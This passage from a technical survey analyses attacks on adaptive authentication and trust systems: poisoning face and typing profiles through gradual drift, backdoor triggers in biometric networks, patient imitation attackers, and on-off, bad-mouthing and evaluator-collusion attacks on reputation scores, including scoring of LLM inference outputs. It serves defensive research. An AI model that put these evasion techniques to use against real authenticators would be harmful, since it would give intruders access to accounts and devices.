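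An attacker who didn't know the network had to prepare the disguises on a different one. The success rate after ten attempts then fell to between 5 and 30 per cent, typically around 15. The attack mostly failed because no disguise was accepted, which happened for about 85 per cent of the pairs. Too little drift after acceptance accounted for only 2 per cent. A real black-box attacker might do worse, because the rule of thumb for choosing when to present a disguise had been fitted to the target system.

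Poisoning the profile lets an attacker who can already unlock the device with a disguise return later without one, as often as they like.

The victim would have little reason to suspect anything, because the systems kept the victim's own pictures in the profile and so rejected the victim hardly more often than before. Lovisotto and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Biggio and co-authors, who used five enrolment pictures and discarded old ones. In those experiments, the victim's login failure rate rose above 40 per cent after five injected samples and above 90 per cent after ten. Discarding old pictures lets the attacker change the profile faster, but it also removes the victim's pictures, and a victim who can't log in will probably enrol again and erase the attacker's progress.

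Kloft and Laskov's second safeguard relies on a limit on false rejections, so it can't stop an attack that causes almost none. It also needs samples known to be the owner's, and Lovisotto and colleagues point out that an authenticator usually has no such set in reserve.

### Detecting drift by its direction

Biggio and co-authors had proposed another defence, which undoes a series of updates if together they move the centre out of a fixed region. Lovisotto and colleagues object that genuine change can also move the centre out of that region. For example, when a man grows a moustache, his pictures cluster in a new part of the space, and a fixed region would exclude them.

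Their own detector compares the directions of consecutive accepted samples. It draws a line from the profile's centre to each sample and calculates the cosine of the angle between that line and the previous sample's line. The cosine is 1 if the lines point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A series of poisoned samples has to lead towards the attacker, so its cosines should be higher than those of ordinary updates. The system removes two consecutive samples if their directions are too similar.

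Lovisotto and colleagues compared the poisoned series with more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, head position, facial hair and glasses. The equal error rate, at which the share of poisoned updates missed equals the share of genuine ones wrongly flagged, was around 7 per cent for most groups and around 14 per cent for glasses. Sunglasses shift every picture of a face in much the same direction, as an attacker's updates do. One of the networks, VGG16, did somewhat better, with rates between 4 and 11 per cent.

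In tests on the rule that uses the centre, the detector had caught more than 99 per cent of attacks by the time of the second injection. At that point the system accepted fewer than 6 per cent of the attacker's undisguised pictures. Detection at the second injection may be too late under the nearest-picture rule, because 38 to 61 per cent of attacks had already succeeded after the first. The detector could still end the attacker's access, but only after the attacker had had a chance to use it.

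An error rate of 7 per cent would also be a burden in daily use, since the system would discard about 70 of every 1,000 genuine updates. The real rate could be lower, because the test grouped similar pictures together, such as all those with glasses, while ordinary use mixes them.

Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test the detector against an attacker who varied the direction, but the geometry of a centre and a radius suggests that varying it would slow the attack only slightly. If the samples fall alternately to the left and right of the straight path, each at an angle φ to it, the sideways movements cancel out and each sample still moves the centre forward by cos φ of a full step. The angle between two consecutive samples is 2φ, so the detector measures cos 2φ.

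At 30 degrees, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5, and the attacker needs 347 samples instead of the 300 in the earlier example with a fixed window, or about 15 per cent more. At 45 degrees, the attacker needs 425 samples and the cosine is 0, as is typical of two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions. An attacker may not have to vary the direction at all if the owner also uses the device, because the detector compares each update with the one before it. The experiment presented the poisoned samples in an unbroken series, but on a shared phone the owner's logins would come between them.

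The calculation assumes that the attacker can place each sample precisely, but a person in disguise has only rough control over the numbers the network computes. A defender could also add up the updates over weeks, because sideways movements cancel in the sum and forward movements accumulate. However, changes from ageing also accumulate, and they become harder to distinguish from an attack over longer periods.

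The closest thing to a test comes from a dissertation on keystroke dynamics, the recognition of people by their typing rhythm. Wang (2020) developed frog-boiling attacks that combine slow changes with random disturbances, so that the samples don't follow a smooth path. The attacks succeeded against classifiers that update themselves. Wang then proposed a detector based on the correlation between successive training samples. Like the comparison of directions, it relies on the idea that samples prepared as a series are related to each other in a way that independent samples are not. These classifiers don't use reinforcement learning either.

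Random disturbances weaken the correlation but don't remove the trend, so there was still a signal for Wang's detector to detect. An attacker who knows the detector and chooses each sample to keep the correlation low would be a harder test for both detectors than random disturbances are.

### Attackers who switch strategies

Drift detectors look for steady change, but an attacker's changes might not be steady. In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) studied attackers who take turns using different strategies. The attackers targeted an intrusion detection system, which labels network traffic as harmless or malicious and retrains as attacks change.

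The attackers and the defender in this experiment both use reinforcement learning, but the detector is a conventional classifier built from decision trees. The attackers are agents that learn to alter malicious packets until the detector classifies them as harmless. Part of their reward depends on being different from one another. The defender is an agent that chooses among four ways of retraining the classifier, some of which rely on human analysts to label examples. It gains reward for high accuracy and loses reward for using a lot of data.

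In the main test, four attackers took turns, and the defender retrained the classifier after each:

| Attacker | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| Second | 96.2% | 34.8% | 92.2% |
| Third | 99.5% | 7.4% | 88.0% |
| Fourth | 94.5% | 4.3% | 92.4% |

Retraining helped each time, but the next attacker undid the benefit. Rivas and Piplai report an average accuracy of 35 per cent after an attack, compared with about 68 per cent in their earlier work with less varied attackers. They conclude that a defender who adapts to the last attack remains vulnerable to a new one.

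The variety of the attackers may not fully explain the decline in accuracy in the main test. In a second test, each attacker had three turns in a row. Accuracy was 89, 32 and 5 per cent after the first attacker's first, second and third turns, even though the defender retrained between turns and no new attacker had arrived. The similar decline in the main test may therefore come partly from repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Testing the same number of attackers without rewarding them for being different would have separated the two effects.

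In these attacks, the attackers find a gap, and when the defender closes it, they look for another. In gradual drift, by contrast, attackers try to make the classifier learn that malicious traffic is normal. The experiment altered packets represented as lists of numbers from a well-known dataset and didn't send them over a live network. The main implication for an authenticator is that responding quickly to the last deception may not protect against the next.

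### Planting a trigger in the training data

Drift and switching both work from outside the system. An attacker with access to the training data can attack more directly by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the model learns during training. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues added a fixed pattern to samples of other people's behaviour, labelled them as the victim's and inserted them into the training data. This was meant to teach the model to identify anyone whose behaviour contains the pattern as the victim.

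Lahrech and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network, without reinforcement learning, on data from 51 people who typed, read, browsed pictures and tapped on their phones. Samples with the trigger got past the networks in 25 to 48 per cent of cases.

The same networks admitted impostors without a trigger in 23 to 40 per cent of cases, which makes that result less serious than it sounds. For typing and reading, the trigger raised an impostor's chance of being admitted by 5 to 10 percentage points. For browsing pictures, samples with the trigger were admitted less often than ordinary impostors. The poisoning was also not especially well hidden, because it raised the rate at which the networks admitted ordinary impostors by 5 to 9 points and lowered the rate at which they recognised the right user by 3 to 9. The experiment shows that poisoned training data can make a weak authenticator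 weaker, but it provides little evidence that poisoning can create a reliable backdoor.

Trigger attacks and drift attacks need different defences. To plant a trigger, an attacker must insert samples into the training data and choose their labels, so restricting who can write to that data would stop the attack. Protecting the stored data would not stop a drift attack, because the attacker never touches it. The system itself labels the attacker's samples as the owner's when it accepts them.

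### Adapting to the owner without adapting to the attacker

Learning more slowly makes it harder for an attacker to shift the profile, but it also delays adaptation to real changes in the owner's behaviour, because the same formula moves the centre in both cases. Suppose an injured hand permanently shifts someone's typing by 0.8 radii, which the system still accepts. With a fixed window of 100 samples, the gap between the profile and the new typing halves every 69 samples. With a window of 1,000, it halves every 693. The larger window also multiplies the attacker's effort by ten, so it slows both of them in the same proportion. A system with unlimited memory and 10,000 stored samples would need another 10,000 to halve the gap, and even more to halve it again. Kloft and Laskov say their own result for unlimited memory is of little practical use because a profile that hardly moves can't follow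 genuine change.

A smaller radius would shorten every step an attacker can take, but it would also cause more false rejections. A designer can limit those rejections by using two thresholds, a loose one for letting the user in and a strict one for updating the profile with the sample. Lovisotto and colleagues note that real systems generally use the same threshold for both, because a strict one would make the profile slow to reflect changes in the user. The profile would be updated mostly with samples that closely match what it already contains.

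The alternative is to ask for evidence from outside the profile. Lovisotto and colleagues cite Windows Hello, which at the time required a PIN or password before it updated a face profile. This check separates the owner from a stranger however similar their samples are, and it lets the profile follow a sudden change that small steps couldn't cover. It doesn't protect against a partner who knows the PIN. It also brings back some of the interruptions that continuous authentication is meant to avoid, although a system could reduce them by asking only when the profile has moved a set distance since the last check.

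Delaying learning is an easier way to get outside evidence. For network traffic, Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new samples for a period such as 24 hours and checking the rate of false alarms before the system learns from them. On a phone, the same delay would give the owner time to notice and report a theft, and the system could then delete the samples it had not yet learned from. The delay would not help against a colleague who borrows the phone for a few minutes a day and always puts it back, because the owner would have no theft to report.

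## What happens when the attacker waits and learns to imitate the user?

An attacker can watch the user long enough to learn to imitate their behavior, instead of gradually shifting the stored profile. Most of what researchers know about this strategy comes from mathematical models and simulations, and none of the work below involved an attack on a reinforcement-learning authenticator.

### A game with three moves

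*Adversarial Attacks on Continuous Authentication Security* (Sarıtaş, Shereen and colleagues, 2019) models the strategy as a game between an attacker and the operator of a company network. The operator has two defences. At the end of each period, a behavioural check compares the activity on an employee's account with a stored model of that employee's behaviour, and blocks the account if the two differ too much. An intrusion detection service looks for signs of an attacker in the company's computers and network, and analysts investigate what it finds.

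The operator moves first, choosing the false-alarm rate of the behavioural check and the amount to spend on intrusion detection. The attacker knows both choices and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to compromise the employee's computer. An attacker who does so then chooses one of three actions in each period:

- Waiting teaches the attacker nothing but carries no risk of detection.
- Listening means recording the employee's activity to learn to imitate it. In the paper's default settings, intrusion detection catches a listening attacker with a probability of 10 per cent per period.
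- Attacking means sending a harmful command that imitates the employee's behaviour. The probability of detection is then 20 per cent.

An attack succeeds if intrusion detection misses it, the imitation passes the behavioural check, and the employee's own activity doesn't cause a false alarm in the same period. Each success gives the attacker a reward of 1 and the operator a reward of −1. The operator receives 0.1 for each period of normal work by the employee, so one successful attack cancels out ten such periods. The attacker values a reward 2 per cent less for each period of delay.

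A failed behavioural check blocks the account, but in each following period the system has a 70 per cent chance of unblocking it. Only intrusion detection removes the attacker and ends the game.

### When to stop listening

Sarıtaş and colleagues worked out the attacker's best response to any settings the operator might choose. The operator can then pick the settings that give the best result against that response.

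The attacker's best action depends on whether the account is blocked and how many observations the attacker has collected. While the account is blocked, the attacker should wait, because there is nothing to observe and any attack would fail. While it is open, waiting only delays the rewards, so the choice is between listening and attacking. Each further observation improves the imitation by less than the one before, while the risk of detection stays the same. Sarıtaş and colleagues proved that the attacker should therefore listen until it has collected a critical number of observations and attack from then on.

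With the default settings, the critical number of observations is 34. The employee produces about ten per period, so listening usually takes four periods. Intrusion detection catches about a third of attackers in that time (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent). The model's formulas imply that the rest carry out three or four successful attacks on average before detection.

Better intrusion detection makes the attacker listen less and attack with a poorer imitation, because listening is riskier. The attacker listens longest when the false-alarm rate is moderate. If the rate is very low, even a poor imitation passes, and if it is very high, the account is blocked so often that more listening isn't worth the risk.

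The operator has to balance stopping attacks against locking the employee out, because a higher false-alarm rate does more of both. An operator who knows what it costs to compromise a computer could instead choose settings that keep the attacker's expected reward below that cost, so that a rational attacker would stay away. In practice, the operator would have to estimate the cost.

### How much the behavioural check still detects

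In the game, the probability that the behavioural check detects an imitation is

detection = Φ( b/σ − (b/σ − Φ⁻¹(η)) / (1 + ε) )

Here b and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the user's behaviour, which the model treats as a single normally distributed number, and η is the false-alarm rate. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The remaining imitation error ε starts at 1 and falls to e^(−γL) after L observations, where γ is the attacker's learning rate.

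Suppose b/σ is 4 and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. In units of the user's standard deviation, the user's behaviour has a mean of 4, and the check rejects anything above 5.645. Before the attacker starts listening, its behaviour has twice the user's mean and standard deviation. The table shows how this changes at the paper's default learning rate of 0.1.

| Remaining error ε | Observations needed | Attacker's mean | Attacker's deviation | Detection |
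|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 0 (limit) | unlimited | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5% |

If the attacker imitates the user perfectly, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A stricter check would not solve the problem. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, it would stop both the attacker and the user 20 per cent of the time. This limit doesn't depend on the normal distribution, since any check based only on behaviour must treat two people alike if they behave alike.

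A good imitation keeps the similarity score high, so it never triggers the safeguards that *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) recommends for low scores. Behaviour therefore can't be the only safeguard against an attacker who can observe the user for long enough. A system could also ask for proof of identity for reasons unrelated to behaviour, such as the size of a payment or the time since the user last entered a PIN.

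The same limit would apply to a reinforcement-learning authenticator whose state included a behavioural score, because a perfect imitator would put the agent in the same state as the user would. Such imitation would be an evasion attack rather than a poisoning attack.

### How well can real attackers imitate?

Sarıtaş and colleagues assumed a learning rate rather than measuring one. An attacker would also have to imitate many features of real behaviour at once.

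Attackers who learn to imitate a user by watching seem to do poorly. *WACA* (2018) tested a system that authenticates users through the sensors in a smartwatch. Participants watched a 15-second video of a legitimate user as often as they liked, then tried to copy the user while wearing the watch. The chance that the system accepted them fell to about 4 per cent when it used more than 15 seconds of sensor readings. *Relative Attention-based One-Class Adversarial Autoencoder for Continuous Authentication of Smartphone Users* (2022) also reports good resistance to impostors who had first watched the owner use the phone.

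Software that has recordings of the user's input is a more serious threat. *GANTouch* (2022) describes "snoop-forge-replay" attacks on typing authenticators, in which the attacker steals samples of the victim's typing, generates new samples from them and feeds these to the system. At the time, nobody had reported how touchscreen authenticators perform against attacks of this kind. The attacker in the game controls the employee's computer and can record and generate input, so the results for people watching a video are weak evidence of what that attacker could do.

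### Trust as a probability

The behavioural check in the game treats each period separately, so an attacker gains no trust from earlier good behaviour. Many other systems accumulate trust, including some that follow the zero-trust approach to security, in which a network keeps verifying users and devices instead of trusting them because they are already inside.

Ge and Zhu (2023), in *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience*, define the trust score as the probability that a user or device is not an adversary. The system updates this probability with Bayes' rule after every act it observes and every piece of additional evidence, such as a security alarm. The rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds, where a trust score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that the user is legitimate:

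new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the act × likelihood ratio of the evidence

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the user is legitimate, divided by its probability if the user is an attacker. Trust rises when the ratio is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

### Fifty harmless acts

Suppose an account starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its user is legitimate. The designers believe that a legitimate user opens an ordinary file rather than a sensitive one 98 per cent of the time, and that an attacker does so about 93.3 per cent of the time. Each ordinary file opened then has a likelihood ratio of 1.05. After fifty of them, the odds are 9 × 1.05⁵⁰, or about 103 to 1, and the trust score is 0.99.

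Then the attacker tries to open something valuable and sets off an alarm that is 20 times as likely for an attacker as for a legitimate user. The odds fall to about 5.2 to 1, which is still a trust score of 0.84. Without the fifty harmless acts, the same alarm would have lowered the odds to 0.45 to 1 and the trust score to 0.31. If the system locks accounts below 0.5, the attacker keeps access only because of the harmless acts. About 61 of them would cancel out the alarm.

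The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the ratio of 1.05 is wrong for this attacker. That ratio would be right if attackers opened ordinary files out of fixed habit, slightly less often than other people. An attacker who is trying to gain trust opens them because of the effect on the score. If they do so exactly as often as a legitimate user, the correct ratio is 1, and the fifty acts provide no evidence either way.

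A designer who doesn't know how many attackers are patient can include both kinds in the calculation. Suppose half of all attackers imitate the user perfectly during this phase and the other half behave as the designers first assumed. Harmless acts gradually rule out the impatient half but can't distinguish the patient half from the user. The odds can therefore never rise above 18 to 1, twice their starting value, however long the good behaviour lasts.

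| Assumption about attackers | Trust after 50 harmless acts | Trust after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None are patient | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Half are patient | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| All are patient | 0.90 | 0.31 |

Even the assumption that half of attackers are patient would be enough to lock the account in this example.

Ge and Zhu also recommend excluding old experience from the trust score because it is weak evidence of whether a user is trustworthy now. If only the last ten acts counted, the score would be about 0.94 before the alarm and 0.42 after it. But a score based only on recent acts also excludes old alarms, which helps an attacker who alternates good and bad behaviour (an on-off attack).

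### Predicting the attacker's strategy

To assign the correct ratios, a designer has to predict an attacker's behavior, which depends on how the system responds. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) argues that many models wrongly treat trust as a fact to estimate from outside, when the parties involved can deliberately shape it.

*A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019), by Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, models this problem as a game of several stages. The defender doesn't know whether a user is legitimate, and the user doesn't know how capable the defender is. Each updates its beliefs from what the other does. The solution is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule.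 The defender therefore calculates likelihood ratios from what a rational attacker would do at each stage. If such an attacker would behave harmlessly at first, early harmless behaviour hardly raises trust.

Huang and Zhu applied the game to a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The attacker first sends deceptive emails to employees, then asks for greater access rights, and finally tries to disrupt the plant. The defender uses the current trust score to decide whether to grant those rights. Bayesian updating corrected a wrong initial belief about the user. A defender who could learn during the game made a stealthy attacker act more cautiously, which reduced losses. A poorly equipped defender also gained from pretending to be a capable one.

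GAZETA, another system by Ge and Zhu, also makes waiting riskier for the attacker. It protects a 5G network in which an attacker uses stolen credentials to move from one machine to the next. At every step, GAZETA uses the trust score to decide whether to require additional authentication, such as a second factor. The credentials expire after a fixed number of steps, and an attacker who hasn't reached the target by then loses access. In simulations, GAZETA gave legitimate users the shortest access times and attackers the longest of the methods Ge and Zhu compared.

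To calculate an equilibrium, the designer has to estimate what each outcome is worth to the attacker. An attacker with different goals or less skill than the designer assumed may follow another strategy. The likelihood ratios would then be wrong again, though perhaps less so than if the designer had ignored strategy.

### Learning a trust threshold

A zero-trust system must also decide how low trust may fall before it acts. *Trust Threshold Policy for Explainable and Adaptive Zero-Trust Defense in Enterprise Networks* (2022), also by Ge and Zhu, treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent has only imperfect information about the true state. Under mild conditions, the best policy is to act when the trust score falls below a threshold, so the system only needs to learn that one number.

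The best threshold for one network may be wrong for another, or for a different attacker. *Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy* (Ge, Li and Zhu, 2023) addressed this with meta-learning, which trains a system on many related problems so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The paper's agent protects an account that an attacker may take over in any period. The agent sees whether there is an alert, then either resets the account or does nothing. In the experiments, intrusion detection raised an alert for 90 per cent of hijacked accounts and 10 per cent of legitimate ones.

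The agent receives a penalty of 15 for leaving a hijacked account alone and 10 for resetting it. For a legitimate account, the penalty is 3 for a reset and zero for leaving it alone. If only the current period mattered, the agent should reset an account whenever its trust score was below 0.625. The learned threshold also reflects later periods, so it depends on how easily attackers take over accounts and how well they keep control of them.

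Ge and colleagues trained the agent on 1,000 simulated scenarios, giving it a starting threshold that needed only one small correction to work well in a new scenario. They compared the adapted threshold with a fixed one that was optimal for the average scenario, first varying the network's vulnerability and then the attacker's ability to stay in the account. As expected, the adapted thresholds were higher for more vulnerable networks and more persistent attackers.

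The meta-learning version had lower average costs in all ten comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 6.5 per cent. Its average cost was 18.98 rather than 19.07 on the least vulnerable networks, and 29.08 rather than 31.10 against attackers of medium persistence. Most of the ten differences were smaller than the standard deviations across the 50 repeated runs.

Ge and colleagues also tested a robust version that minimises the worst-case loss. They based the range of attackers on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack groups, and took the number of techniques each group is known to use as a rough guide to its persistence.

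| Attackers | Fixed threshold | Meta-learning | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the catalogue | 28.89 | 27.89 | 32.11 |
| Worst case | 36.18 | 33.75 | 32.48 |

The robust version cost 15 per cent more than the meta-learning version against the usual mix of attackers and 4 per cent less in the worst case. The attacks were simulated, and only the frequency of each level of persistence came from the catalogue.

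### Would a patient attacker fool the learned policy?

The model behind this policy includes the risk that an attacker takes over a good account at any time, which gives some protection against accumulated trust. If the probability of a takeover is 5 per cent per period, the trust score can't exceed 0.95 before the next observation, however long the account has behaved well. A single alert then lowers it to 0.68 or less.

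An attacker who avoids alerts could still mislead the system. Ge and colleagues call the attacker's persistence "stealthiness", but in their equations it affects only how long the attacker keeps the account. In their model, a hijacked account causes an alert 90 per cent of the time even if the attacker is doing nothing. The system therefore treats each quiet period as strong evidence of legitimacy, with a likelihood ratio of 9. With the same takeover probability and an attacker who keeps the account 80 per cent of the time, one quiet period raises a trust score from 0.5 to 0.92, which is a larger version of the error with the fifty harmless acts.

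A quiet attacker might also influence how the system adapts to a new network. If the system estimated that network's vulnerability from recent alerts, a lack of alerts would make the network look safer than it was, and the system would lower its threshold. Both weaknesses are inferences from the published equations. The simulated attackers did not adjust their behaviour to the trust score.

Some newer systems learn to judge trust without a fixed model of the attacker. *Model-Free Zero Trust Defense Method Based on Recurrent Actor-Critic Framework* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a recurrent neural network that estimates a user's trustworthiness from past observations. It reports excellent performance in a simulation built from security datasets and real-world data. *ZT-DAC* (2026) uses conventional machine learning to predict trust scores for access requests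 in electricity networks, and its predictions explained 89 per cent of the variation in the scores of a generated dataset.

These systems have no hand-written likelihood ratio, but they can learn a similar one from their training data. If the attackers in the data always act quickly, only legitimate users will have long harmless histories, and the system will learn to trust such histories. Training on attackers who wait for different lengths of time would make a long harmless history weaker evidence that a user is legitimate.

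## How are trust scores exploited among devices, vehicles and software agents?

Cars that warn each other of accidents, household devices that rely on outside services and software agents that share a task all have to decide whose messages to act on. Cryptography can prove that a message came from a registered sender and wasn't changed on the way, but it can't prove that the sender is honest. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2025) describes trust scores as a second line of defence against insiders who hold valid credentials and send false information. It adds that trust models can't protect a vehicle network completely, since a trustworthy vehicle may not stay trustworthy.

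A trust score among devices, vehicles and software agents is a reputation, a summary of how a party has behaved. It often includes reports from third parties, unlike the session scores that a single operator computes. An attacker can therefore influence it by behaving well for a time or by lying about another party.

Five of the systems in the experiments below use reinforcement learning to set or apply trust among vehicles, and the other four update trust with fixed formulas. None of the experiments attacked an authenticator that uses reinforcement learning.

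### Counting good and bad acts

A common way to compute a reputation is to count good acts g and bad acts b:

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution describing what an observer should believe about the party's chance of behaving well next time. The added 1 and 2 give an unknown party a score of 0.5. Ten good acts raise it to 11/12, or 0.92, and 50 raise it to 51/52, or 0.98. *Reinforcement Learning Based Neighbour Selection for VANET with Adaptive Trust Management* (Sarker, Shen and Babar, 2023) starts from this rule to judge whether a neighbouring vehicle passes on the data packets it receives.

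In an on-off attack, a party alternates good and bad behaviour to keep its score from falling below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a party with 50 good acts can follow them with 50 bad ones and still have a score of exactly 0.5. A 51st bad act would bring the score below the threshold, but if the party instead mixes good and bad acts evenly from that point, it can continue indefinitely.

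Designers usually respond by giving bad acts more weight. If each bad act counts as ten, the score after 50 good acts and b bad ones is 51 / (52 + 10b), which drops below 0.5 at the sixth bad act. In the long run, the attacker can keep the score at 0.5 or above only if at most one act in eleven is bad. With a threshold of 0.8, the limit is one in 41, compared with one in five if both kinds of act weigh the same.

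The formula doesn't account for how much damage a bad act does. One dropped packet in eleven may hardly affect a network, but an attacker could also build trust with ten accurate reports of light traffic and then use it to make a false collision warning credible.

### False accusation and false praise

Many systems also base trust scores partly on reports from others. An attacker can falsely report bad conduct, which is called bad-mouthing, or falsely report good conduct to raise an accomplice's score, which is called ballot-stuffing.

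Weighting bad acts heavily stops an on-off attack, but it also makes false accusation much more effective. Suppose an honest party has ten good acts and a score of 0.92, and the system treats a report like an act it observed itself. If each bad act counts as ten, one false accusation lowers the score to 11/22, or 0.5, and the party needs 110 more good acts to return to 0.92. With equal weights, the accusation would lower the score only to 0.85, and eleven good acts would repair it.

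The same rule weakens false praise. An accomplice with five bad acts needs five false reports of good conduct to return to a score of 0.5 if good and bad acts have equal weight, but 50 if each bad act counts as much as ten good ones. A heavy penalty is therefore reasonable for an act that the system has observed and verified, but dangerous for an accusation that anyone can make.

### Forgetting old evidence

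Behaviour changes, so many systems give old evidence less weight over time. One method multiplies both counts by a factor just below 1 before adding each new act. With a factor of 0.9, the counts never total more than ten if both kinds of act are weighted equally. The table compares four rules, all with a threshold of 0.5.

| Rule | Bad acts to fall below 0.5 after 50 good ones | Good acts to reach 0.5 after 20 bad ones | Score after ten good acts and one false accusation |
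|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no forgetting | 51 | 20 | 0.85 |
| Bad acts count as ten, no forgetting | 6 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights, factor 0.9 | 7 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Bad acts count as ten, factor 0.9 | 1 | 22 | 0.38 |

Forgetting gives old acts less weight, so a trust score falls faster after bad acts and recovers faster after good ones. With both forgetting and a heavy penalty for bad acts, a single bad act after 50 good ones brings the score below 0.5. A single good act then brings it back above 0.5, so an attacker who strikes rarely would lose very little.

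Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things*, object to the usual emphasis on recent behaviour because a malicious service provider can regain trust with a few good transactions, and a good provider can lose it through a brief technical fault. Giving old evidence more weight would protect the good provider but give attackers longer to exploit the system. Their model therefore gives equal weight to a provider's previous score and the newest evidence.

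Giving the past score and the new rating equal weight halves the influence of the past in every round. If a provider with a score of 0.9 starts delivering service that devices rate at 0.1, its score falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three rounds. If it then returns to service rated at 0.9, its score rises to 0.73 in two rounds, above the scheme's trust threshold of 0.7.

Each device also smooths its own ratings before reporting them. It keeps a window of recent ratings that lengthens when transactions are rare, so that a few ratings never decide the result alone. It then multiplies the smoothed average by a penalty that depends on how many ratings are below 0.3. At one of the permitted settings, a single such rating halves the device's trust in the provider. The formula implies that a provider could easily avoid this penalty by keeping bad service just good enough for a rating above 0.3, though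 its average would still fall.

Ziauddin and colleagues report that their model identified on-off attackers, which alternate between good and poor service, with about 44 per cent better accuracy than existing schemes. The attackers in their threat model don't adjust the quality of their service to the trust formula.

### Deciding whose reports to believe

In the same scheme, a central server collects the devices' reports on a provider and tries to discard dishonest ones. It sorts the reports into three groups, according to whether they rate the provider low, middle or high. Among the groups that contain at least a third of the devices, it selects the one whose members have the best record of accurate rating. A device outside this group can still influence the result if its own record is above 0.3 in a neighbouring group, or above 0.7 in a group at the opposite end.

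A device's record is its average accuracy across all the providers it has rated, so a device that rates nine providers accurately and always lies about a tenth could have a record of 0.9. Its false accusations would keep passing the strictest filter. This is an inference from the published rules. A filter based on the device's record for that particular provider would catch the lies sooner, but would have less evidence about each device.

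Accuracy here also means agreement with the selected group, since the server has no independent knowledge of the service. Tian, Ding and colleagues at the company DGrid AI examined the weakness of such a standard in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026). They study networks where many operators are paid to run language models. Other participants, called evaluators, score the answers from 0 to 10, and the combined score determines the payment.

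The network gives each evaluator a trust weight w and updates it after every job:

new w = w × (1 + λ × (0.5 − d))

Here λ is a learning rate, and d is one-tenth of the distance between the evaluator's score and the combined score. The weight has an upper and a lower limit. An evaluator therefore gains trust whenever its score is within five points of the combined score, even if the evaluator is lying by a wide margin.

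For example, two honest evaluators give an answer 8 points and an attacker gives it 4. With equal weights, the combined score is 6.67. The attacker's d is 0.27, so its weight rises, though more slowly than the honest evaluators' weights. After enough rounds, all three may reach the upper limit and count equally. If the attacker gives 0 points instead, the combined score is 5.33 and its d is 0.53. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker loses only a third of a per cent of its weight per job.

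Tian and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs per setting, drawing three of five evaluators for each job. When four of the five were malicious and lowered their scores, the average payment fell by 52.2 per cent with trust weights and by 52.1 per cent with a plain average. When the four raised their scores instead, payments rose by 39.4 and 39.3 per cent respectively. The researchers say the trust weights made practically no difference because the evaluators help set the standard they are judged against and because the weights drift towards their upper limit.

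No method based on agreement could be expected to work when four of five evaluators are malicious. Taking the median of the scores did slightly worse than averaging them, with payments falling by 57.2 per cent and rising by 44.9 per cent, because the median follows the majority. The example shows that the update formula would also tolerate a lone attacker.

An on-off version of the attack, in which malicious evaluators lied only some of the time, changed the average payment by just 2.2 per cent. However, each lie was randomly too high or too low, so overpayments and underpayments largely cancelled out. Lies that always favoured one operator would not cancel out in this way.

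Agreement among evaluators can also mislead without any attacker. Across all tasks, one evaluator's scores were negatively correlated with a separate measure of answer quality, and including them made the plain average less accurate. The median then had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the average. Tian and colleagues suggest occasional test jobs with known answers, which would provide a standard for the weights that doesn't depend on the evaluators.

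### Letting an agent choose the rule

The penalties and forgetting factors above are fixed, so an attacker who learns them can plan around them. Some researchers therefore let a reinforcement-learning agent choose how strongly the system responds.

Gyawali, Qian and Hu (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Reputation Policy*, applied this idea to vehicles that report each other's misbehaviour. Attackers send false feedback to make detection less accurate, and can exploit reputation updates that are too weak or too strong. Roadside servers use Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of merging uncertain evidence, to combine the feedback, and use the result to predict the average number of true messages. An agent then chooses the update policy that should best encourage vehicles to report truthfully. In simulations, the vehicles sent more true feedback on average than under an existing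 update policy.

The design assumes that vehicles respond to incentives, but an attacker who wants to mislead the agent is harder to handle. If the agent's reward depends on the number of true messages predicted from the vehicles' own feedback, a group of colluding vehicles might make a bad policy look successful. Whether they could would depend on the size of the group and how well the servers detect coordinated false feedback.

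*An adaptive trust threshold based on Q-Learning for detecting intelligent attacks* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies Q-learning to the trust threshold in vehicle networks. With a moving threshold, an on-off attacker can no longer stay above a fixed line, but it can try to influence how the threshold moves. Suppose an agent is rewarded for excluding attackers and penalized for excluding honest vehicles. If an attacker's accomplices dispute every exclusion, correct exclusions could look like mistakes, and the agent would learn a more lenient threshold. This possibility follows from Q-learning in general, and basing the reward on evidence the attacker can't reach would prevent it.

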